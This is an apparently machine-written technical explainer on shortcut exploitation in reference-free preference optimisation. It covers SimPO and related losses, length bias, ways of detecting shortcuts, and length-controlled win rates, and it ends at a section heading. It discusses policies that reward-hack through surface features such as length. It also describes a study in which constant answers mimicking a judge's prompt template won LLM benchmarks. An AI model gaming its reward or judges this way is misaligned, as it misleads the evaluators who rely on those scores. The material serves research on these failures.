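# Shortcut exploitation in reference-free preference optimisation

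## Preference pairs and rewards without a reference model

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better and one worse, and train the model to give the better answer a higher score. In reference-free preference optimisation, the score depends only on the model's own probabilities, while other methods also use a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed the best-known reference-free method, Simple Preference Optimization, and tested it on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

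A model trained with reference-free preference optimisation can lower its loss without giving better answers, for instance by changing the length of its answers or how predictable their wording is. These features are shortcuts, and several of them result from how the method calculates an answer's score.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a response finishes when the model emits a special end token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

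$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, meaning the model under training. The log of a probability is never above zero, so adding tokens never raises a response's total log-probability. A careful 300-token answer will normally have a much lower total than a careless 30-token one. Dividing the total by $|y|$ gives an average per token, which makes responses of different lengths comparable. An average of −1.0 means a geometric mean probability per token of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, whether the response has 30 tokens or 300.

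Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the two stages that normally come before preference training. Pretraining raises the log-probability of trillions of tokens of text, and supervised fine-tuning does the same for a curated set of prompts and answers. Both stages weight every token equally. Neither provides information about which of two passable answers is better, so preference pairs are used to supply it.

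### Where the labels come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats as standard a procedure in which a fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. New human labels are expensive. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) collected none and instead reused 64,000 human judgements of Reddit summaries that other models had written.

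Much of the later work replaces the human labeller with a model. For UltraFeedback, a dataset that recurs throughout the research on reference-free methods, GPT-4 rated four completions per prompt side by side on fine-grained criteria and scored each one separately for overall quality (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). To train on pairs, researchers then reduce the four to one chosen and one rejected response.

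Meng and colleagues trained their "Base" models on UltraFeedback's own responses. For the "Instruct" models, they kept only the dataset's prompts, sampled five new responses to each from the starting model, and scored them with a reward model called PairRM. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Fixed pairs collected before training are offline data, and pairs sampled from the policy as it trains are on-policy data. The Instruct pairs fall between the two, because Meng and colleagues sampled them from the starting model, but only once, before training.

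The choice of labeller makes a large difference. When ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, replaced PairRM, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7% to 53.7% for Llama 3 8B. This benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge responses to 805 instructions and statistically adjusts for response length. SimPO's settings changed at the same time, which slightly confounds the comparison. But DPO, the method SimPO was meant to improve on, also rose from 40.3% to 48.2% with the new labels, so the labels probably account for most of SimPO's gain.

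Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) introduced a variant for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took three translations of each sentence (GPT-4's, their own model's and the human reference), scored them with two automatic quality metrics and kept the best and the worst as the preference pair. The rejected translation may still be good. The same is true of rejected responses in other preference data, because the label records only which response was preferred, not by how much or why.

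### From the Bradley-Terry model to DPO

To learn from such labels one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired contests. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of one response winning depends on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

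where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. One fits the rewards by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older pipeline, developers fit a separate reward model with this loss and then train the policy to earn high reward from it. From that reward they subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the reference model is a frozen copy of the initial policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate,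 and it keeps the policy's answers varied when they might otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward response. The pipeline uses a lot of memory because, by Wang and colleagues' count, it holds four models at once (policy, reference, reward model, and a value model that estimates expected reward).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

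$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up where the reward is high. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and too expensive to estimate in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, though, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

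$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ is DPO's implicit reward, a score computed from the policy's probabilities in place of a reward model's output. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the RLHF penalty as implicitly built into the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

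The reference model also keeps a 500-token answer from starting training at a disadvantage to a 50-token one, though this effect is less often mentioned. DPO's reward measures how much training has *changed* the probability of a response. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so every response has reward zero regardless of its length, and every pair has the same loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Without a reference model, the reward formula must account for length in some other way.

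### SimPO in two steps

One of Meng and colleagues' two complaints about the reference model was the extra memory and processing time it requires. Xu and colleagues had already estimated that it doubled both. The measured savings were smaller. When training Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation. The memory saving is probably so far from half because a frozen model needs no gradients or optimiser state. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model in a separate pass, which is not standard practice.

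Their other complaint matters more to their argument. DPO's reward uses the reference model, but the trained policy generates answers without it. DPO therefore optimises one quantity in training while, on their account, something close to the average log-probability guides generation. The two quantities can rank the same responses differently. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by DPO's own reward, almost half had a *lower* average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

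That mismatch is real, but the claim about generation is imprecise. Average log-probability ranks candidates in beam search and multiple-choice tests, though the SimPO evaluations mostly used neither. For AlpacaEval 2, the models sampled their answers token by token at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9. For Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, they took the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure compares whole responses by average log-probability.

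Suppose one simply deletes the reference from DPO's reward. That leaves $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the summed log-probability, and the handicap on long answers returns in full. If the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probabilities of long text until the sum catches up, and models trained this way drift towards long, repetitive output. SimPO's first step is therefore length normalisation:

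$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second step adds a target margin $\gamma>0$ inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the predicted probability of the chosen response winning becomes $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma)$. Statisticians know such an offset as a home advantage, here awarded to the rejected response. The motive came from classification, where a wider margin between classes usually helps a model generalise. Putting both steps together:

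$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 as a general guide, and used $\beta=2.0$ and $\gamma=1.6$ for their Mistral 7B Base model. Setting $\gamma$ too high made the answers worse. The margin is soft, so a pair whose reward gap is exactly $\gamma$ still has a loss of 0.69, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

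Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, doubt the classification explanation for the margin. When they added a margin $\gamma$ to DPO, performance steadily declined as $\gamma$ grew. They argue that SimPO's margin stands in for the missing reference model, and the algebra supports this. DPO's loss uses the policy's log-probability gap minus the reference model's gap, so the reference already acts as a margin, with a different value for each pair. SimPO's $\gamma$ corresponds to an imaginary reference model that prefers the chosen response by the same length-averaged amount in every pair.

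### The gradient

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest; training steps the opposite way. For SimPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

$$s_\theta=\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w)+\gamma\big)$$

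The factor $s_\theta$ is the weight of the pair and lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy scores the rejected response higher. When the chosen response leads by much more than $\gamma$, the weight is close to 0 and the pair contributes almost nothing. DPO has a similar weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

Inside the bracket, the term in $y_w$ pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the term in $y_l$ pushes the rejected response's down. Unlike DPO's terms, both are divided by response length. DPO gives every token in both responses a coefficient of the same size, so a long response contributes more to the update than a short one. SimPO gives each response the same total weight and divides it equally among the tokens, so a token in a short response gets more weight than a token in a long one.

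### One pair, worked through

Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected response has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The policy already assigns a higher probability per token to the chosen response (a geometric mean of 0.37 against 0.30). But the summed log-probabilities are −200 and −120, so the rejected response scores much higher, only because it is shorter.

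With $\beta=2$, SimPO's rewards are −2.0 and −2.4, a gap of 0.4 in favour of the chosen response. Subtracting $\gamma=1.6$ leaves −1.2, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1.2)\approx1.46$ and the weight is $\sigma(1.2)\approx0.77$. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51 and the weight 0.40, so the margin nearly doubles the update's weight on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. The update then pushes each rejected token down by $2\times0.77/100\approx0.015$ and each chosen token up by half that.

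With a summed reward, the same pair would count as a gross error. At $\beta=0.1$ the gap is −8, the loss is 8.0 and the weight is almost exactly 1. If the rejected response's reward stayed the same, the chosen response's average log-probability per token would have to rise to −0.6 for the two rewards to be equal, which means raising its mean token probability from 0.37 to 0.55.

SimPO's loss on the pair would fall to 0.69 if the two averages differed by 0.8 rather than 0.2. This would happen if the chosen average rose to −0.4, if the rejected average fell to −1.8, or if both fell, to −1.5 and −2.3 respectively.

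### Four relatives

RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) all scored responses with the policy's probabilities alone before SimPO did. In the table, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the summed log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar s_w$ and $\bar s_l$ are the per-token averages, and $o=e^{\bar s}/(1-e^{\bar s})$ is the corresponding odds. An imitation term is an extra loss that directly raises the log-probability of a good response, as in supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives the preference term for the 200/100-token pair.

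| Method | Preference term | Length-normalised | Margin | Imitation term | Value on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | $\max(0,\ \bar s_l-\bar s_w)$ | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta-s_w+s_l)$ | no | yes ($\delta$) | yes | 81 ($\delta=1$) |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)$ | no | no | yes | 8.0 ($\beta=0.1$) |
| ORPO | $-\log\sigma(\log o_w-\log o_l)$ | yes | no | yes | 0.55 |
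| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar s_w-\beta\bar s_l-\gamma)$ | yes | yes ($\gamma$) | no | 1.46 ($\beta=2$, $\gamma=1.6$) |

The values are on different scales, but the methods that use sums clearly differ from those that use averages. SLiC-HF and CPO have a large error to correct, while RRHF has none because its term is zero once the averages are in the right order.

Averaging was already in use in 2023, when *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues) scored responses this way and applied its loss to every pair among several ranked responses. *RRHF* left out the margin because results were good without it and tuning it took time. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also starts from the average, then converts it into odds. *RainbowPO* (Zhao and colleagues) shows that ORPO's preference term closely approximates a length-normalised, reference-free DPO loss with $1/(1-e^{\bar s_l})$ in place of $\beta$.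 For the pair above, the approximation gives a gap of 0.29, and the exact figure is 0.30.

CPO derives the summed score from DPO by assuming a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability, so the two reference terms cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference, a policy that exactly matches the distribution of the preferred data. Training never has such a policy, and ordinary DPO uses the starting model as its reference. The theorem therefore justifies dropping the reference model algebraically, but it doesn't show that CPO behaves like ordinary DPO.

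The margins in SLiC-HF and SimPO are hard to compare directly because SLiC-HF's applies to summed log-probabilities and SimPO's to per-token averages. Zhao and colleagues set SLiC-HF's margin $\delta$ to 1.0, so the preference term is exactly zero once the whole chosen response is at least $e\approx2.7$ times as probable as the rejected one. SimPO's $\gamma=1.6$ with $\beta=2$ corresponds to a margin of 0.8 per token, or a difference of 160 in the summed log-probabilities for two responses of 200 tokens each.

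All four older methods include an imitation term, for slightly different reasons. In RRHF, it raises the probability of the best-ranked response and has the same weight as the ranking loss. Hong and colleagues treat it as central because ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. CPO uses it to keep the policy near the preferred data. SLiC-HF uses it in place of the RLHF penalty to keep the policy near its fine-tuned starting point, and the target need not be the chosen response of the pair. The formula in *SLiC-HF* has no reference probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues note in that paper that the method needs no extra copy of the fine-tuned weights, although *RainbowPO* lists SLiC-HF among the methods with a reference model.

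SimPO has neither a reference model nor an imitation term. For each response in a pair, its loss uses only the average log-probability per token under the model being trained.

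## What counts as a shortcut and how it is detected

A policy can lower SimPO's loss by learning what makes chosen responses better, or by learning features that merely accompany them, such as length. More exactly, a feature of a response is a shortcut for a given loss and dataset if two conditions hold:

- The policy can lower the loss by making responses with the feature more or less probable, because the feature goes with the labels or enters the scoring formula.
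- Changing the feature alone, for the same prompt and with everything else fixed, would not make the answer better.

"Better" refers to the standard that the labels are supposed to measure, which is usually what careful human readers would prefer.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, formalise a similar idea for separate reward models. They divide a response's features into $z_g$, which carries the desired traits, and $z_s$, which is spurious. The true reward depends on $z_g$ alone. A reward model $r$ has learned a shortcut if its accuracy collapses on data where $z_g$ has the same distribution as before but $z_s$ no longer goes with the chosen responses:

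$$P_{\text{new}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]\ll P_{\text{train}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]$$

Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of training pairs. A reward model that only counts tokens will be right on 80% of similar pairs, and on 50% of pairs where length is unrelated to the labels.

This test can miss shortcuts in a reference-free method, because the method's reward can favour a feature before training uses any labels. For example, a summed log-probability favours short responses however the labels relate to length. Accuracy might then be poor on both sets of pairs, so there would be no collapse to detect. The definition therefore mentions the scoring formula as well as the labels.

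### Three separate claims

When researchers write that a method exploits length, they may mean any of three things:

- The formula claim: the scoring formula favours the feature. Algebra can settle this, or one can score some responses with the untrained policy.
- The learning claim: training on fixed pairs teaches the feature, so that the implicit reward depends on it more after training than before. Testing this takes controlled pairs, scored at both points.
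- The output claim: the trained policy produces more of the feature in its own answers. Testing this means sampling answers to new prompts before and after training, with the same generation settings.

A length bias in the training formula is not evidence that the trained policy has the same bias. Summed log-probabilities favour short answers, yet policies trained on them tend to write longer ones.

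A policy that has learned a shortcut won't necessarily show it in its output. Training scores existing, complete responses, whereas generation picks one token at a time, so a policy may rank a kind of response highly and still rarely write it.

Longer output does not prove that the policy learned to favour length from the preference pairs. An imitation term on long responses could lengthen its answers even without the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. The answers may also be longer because they cover more, in which case the extra length is not a fault.

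### Neighbouring terms

A spurious correlation is a property of data. If annotators picked the longer of two equally good answers in 65% of pairs, length and preference are correlated in that data whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Reward hacking is behaviour in which a policy earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Over-optimisation occurs when the training reward keeps rising while real quality starts to fall. Showing it requires measuring quality at several checkpoints.

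Writers often merge these terms. Ye and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "over-optimization" for the same problem. Deng and Yang (2024), in a blog post, use "Data-Induced Reward Hacking" for the way data and offline training can reinforce spurious features. Merging the terms makes it easy to overstate a result. A count of response lengths in a dataset establishes a correlation in the data, but it doesn't show how any policy behaves. A policy might also pad its answers from the first checkpoint without getting worse later, which would be hacking without over-optimisation.

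### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks about a medicine's side effects, and one answer lists six while the other lists two. The longer answer is better because it covers more side effects. Padding the shorter answer to the same word count would still leave four of them out, so length is a shortcut here and coverage is not. Because the longer answer also has better coverage, a policy trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to favour either feature.

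In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs of answers that separate length from coverage. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after roughly 40% of the text. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs, so none of them ignored coverage. In the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the original by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24, while GPT-4o was almost neutral (−4) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer (−12). The sets are small and one model wrote all the padding, but it seems that the same judge can reward both coverage and length itself.

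A numbered list helps a cook follow a recipe but would be inappropriate in a letter of condolence, so the definition holds the prompt fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, likewise let a feature depend on both the prompt and the response, since a recipe is a helpful answer to a question about cooking but not to one about history. The shortcut is to write lists regardless of the prompt. Averaging over prompts can hide this, because if lists improve half of the answers and damage the other half equally, their average effect is zero.

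If the aim is to please a judge who likes bold type, bold type makes answers better and is not a shortcut. But the judge usually stands in for other readers, so whether bold type is a shortcut depends on their taste. When Soumik's judges compared markdown with plain prose of the same content, four of the five chose markdown in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two human annotators chose it in 57%, so most of those four judges' preference would count as a shortcut.

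A judge's preference for length also needs to be compared with people's. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures from AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 preferred the longer response with probability 0.68 and human annotators did so with probability 0.64, so GPT-4's preference was only slightly stronger. The human figure isn't a pure measure of quality either, because hurried readers may also reward length.

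### Correlations and matched pairs

The easiest way to detect a length shortcut is to correlate reward with length over many responses. Ye and colleagues did this on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Their training method, PRISM, penalises such correlations and brought all three close to zero. Meng and colleagues ran a similar check on SimPO's reward.

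A correlation does not isolate the effect of length. If $W=1$ marks long responses and $W=0$ short ones, the simple comparison estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=0]$$

and this difference includes everything else that distinguishes long responses from short ones. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also have more typos and sloppier formatting. A comparison by sentiment would then pick up the effect of the typos too, and could show a large effect for a reward model that is completely insensitive to sentiment. In the medicine example, a reward model that tracked coverage perfectly and ignored length would still correlate with length.

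Near-zero correlations are also ambiguous. Length might raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others, or training might have removed credit that longer answers deserved. The features that Ye and colleagues extract for PRISM include length and sycophancy, but also GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and it is odd to decorrelate a reward from helpfulness. For reference-free methods, a correlation in the trained policy also mixes the formula claim with the learning claim, so separating them requires the starting policy's correlation as a baseline.

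Another approach is to sort preference pairs by which response is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{LB}=\text{Acc}_{\text{chosen is longer}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{chosen is shorter}}$$

A judge that is right on 80% of the pairs where the chosen response is longer and on 50% of the rest has a length bias of 30 points. Its overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. It is 71% if the chosen response is longer in 70% of them, and 65% if it is longer in half. The same paper found that the mix had a severe effect for informativeness, a feature related to length. Judges of answers about images were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but did little better than guessing when it was misleading in 50%.

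One can also keep only pairs of similar length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this when testing for biases other than length, and caps the ratio of rejected to chosen length at 2.0. This is a loose match, since a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would still pass. But tight matching discards the pairs in which one answer is longer because it covers more. Matched responses may still differ in tone or layout, and accuracy on pairs does not show what a policy will write.

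### Edits that change one feature

A more direct test changes one feature of a response and checks whether the reward moves. Reber and colleagues define the target as an average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the feature. Perfect pairs of this kind are out of reach. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats them as intractable and substitutes rewrites by a language model, which usually alter more than the instructions ask. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos whatever feature it is supposed to change. When Reber and colleagues had responses rewritten to reverse their sentiment and then rewritten back, the reward model ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution.

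Reber and colleagues take an answer without the feature, ask a language model to add it, then ask the model to remove it again. They compare the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the first with the original. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so that side effect cancels. They prove that this estimate of the feature's effect on the reward is unbiased if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the reward without interacting with the feature.

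SimPO's reward violates the additivity condition when the feature is length. Suppose the rewriter introduces an odd phrase that lowers the summed log-probability by 5. With $\beta=2$, the phrase lowers the reward by 0.10 in a 100-token answer and by 0.05 in a 200-token one, so the errors do not cancel. Any implicit reward also depends on exact wording. An 8B policy may give GPT-4o's text a lower reward only because the policy tends to generate different wording for the same content. Comparing two rewrites should remove much, but probably not all, of that effect.

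The measured effect of an edit also depends on which response is edited. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took pairs of correct answers to 500 maths and science questions, one written more clearly than the other, and padded either the better or the worse one. They counted the verdicts that changed and subtracted the number that changed when they resent an identical prompt. With padding on the worse answer, five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 3 verdicts in 100. With padding on the better answer, they changed 10 to 19 in 100, mostly against the padded answer. A test that pads only the worse answer would therefore miss that these judges penalise padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favoured padding, choosing the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when it was padded.

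The direction of a length shortcut may therefore depend on the judge's age, with older models labelling padded answers as better and newer ones labelling them as worse. Soumik's results are consistent with this, since the three judges that favoured padded answers are older models. But Lukassen and colleagues instructed judges to ignore length, while Soumik used a minimal baseline prompt, which could explain part of the difference. Neither study trained a policy on the resulting labels, so the learning and output claims remain open for the newer judges.

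Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone still changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100, although such a rewrite may also make the answer less clear.

### Length-controlled win rates

The methods so far examine scores for existing text. To evaluate what a trained policy writes, researchers usually compare its answers with a baseline model's and report a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate can change greatly with length. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

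They then asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. Their estimate comes from a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

$$q(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

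Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the evaluated model and the baseline, and $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are regression coefficients, unrelated to the policy's parameters. The model term captures overall quality. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies tanh to limit the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which Dubois and colleagues estimate once across all models on the leaderboard. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change old scores.

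To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average over instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For example, if the model and instruction terms are zero, $\phi=1$, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the regression predicts a 68% chance of winning. Without the length term, it predicts 50%.

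The adjustment shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range under the two prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models compared and a p-value of 0.07, this improvement is likely but not certain. On the leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 that gives short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while several preference-trained open models fell. Dubois and colleagues think such models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

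Length control can remove real gains in quality. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the regression can attribute the gain to length and subtract it. It can also inflate the scores of short answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They left an answer intact only if it was much better than the baseline's and of similar length. Every bad answer was now short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

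Ordinary instructions about length can also change the adjusted score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The formula also has no term for lists, bold type or tone. Dubois and colleagues point out that such features could be added to the regression, but someone must first suspect that a feature affects the score.

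### Constant answers that win benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested the judges with null models, programs that return the same text for every instruction. A human reader would give such answers no wins. On AlpacaEval 2, with a November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo model as the judge, constant answers containing only self-praise or a claim to meet the grading criteria won less than 1% of comparisons.

The successful answers imitated the structure of the judge's prompt, so the judge misidentified the texts it was supposed to compare. Zheng and colleagues wrote one such answer by hand, then improved it by adding a prefix found through automated search. The search used public UltraFeedback instructions and none from the benchmarks. The table compares the results with those of the best verified models as of October 2024. MT-Bench scores single answers from 1 to 10.

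| Benchmark | Handwritten constant answer | With searched prefix | Best verified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control raised the handwritten answer's score by 17 points, because the answer was short and the adjustment compensated for that. A constant answer has a constant length, so the length difference varies only with the length of the baseline's answer, which depends on the instruction. This gives the regression little information for estimating the effect of length. More basically, length control corrects the judge's verdicts only for length, so if the verdicts don't concern the answer's content, the corrected score doesn't either. A filter for improbable text also failed, since the handwritten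 answer was no more improbable under GPT-2 than the least probable of GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers.

The experiment supports none of the three claims about training, because Zheng and colleagues constructed these answers deliberately rather than obtaining them by optimising a preference loss. A policy trained on UltraFeedback pairs is not exposed to AlpacaEval's judging template, so it is unlikely to learn the same trick. It could more easily learn to praise its own answers, but the judge almost always rejected constant answers that did only that.

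## Why training favours surface features

There are reasons to expect a policy to learn length before it learns quality. They fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. Surface features agree with the labels more often than chance.
2. Networks represent such features more easily than quality and learn them earlier.
3. A pairwise loss depends only on the differences between two responses, so any feature that separates them can lower it.
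4. An implicit reward depends on particular tokens, so what a policy learns from one response carries over to others largely through shared wording.

The first three reasons apply to every loss on preference pairs, including the loss used to train a separate reward model. The fourth applies only when the reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. This is true of both DPO and SimPO, so none of the four reasons is specific to reference-free methods.

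### Surface features agree with the labels

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's responses and $p_r$ of the second's, and the two models write independently. Someone who guesses from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both responses have it or neither does, will be right with probability

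$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 40%, bullet points alone predict 65% of the labels. The accuracy is 50% only if the two rates are equal, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't make the rates equal.

A feature that predicts preference labels with only 50% accuracy overall can still be usable. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are chat, and the model behind the chosen responses uses bullet points 40 percentage points more often than the model behind the rejected ones on maths, and 40 points less often on chat. Bullet points then predict the labels with 50% accuracy overall but 70% within each domain, and a policy can easily distinguish maths from chat.

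Training favours surface features less when responses come from many models, because a model that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. These differences cancel completely only if the feature is unrelated to quality. Curci and colleagues tested this with a length-normalised version of DPO that keeps the reference model. Training a 1B model on data from many generators, ranked by a language model judge, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of generators, with the larger model's response always labelled as chosen, left the average almost unchanged (−0.1). The labelling method also differed, so surface features may not explain the whole gap. But adding generators without a judge closed part of the gap for most of the models tested, which suggests that generator diversity itself helps.

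Newer judges may label padded answers as worse, which would reverse the correlation between length and the labels. The policy could still exploit length, because a feature that agrees with the labels in 35% of pairs is as useful as one that agrees in 65% if the policy learns the opposite preference.

### Networks learn simple features earlier

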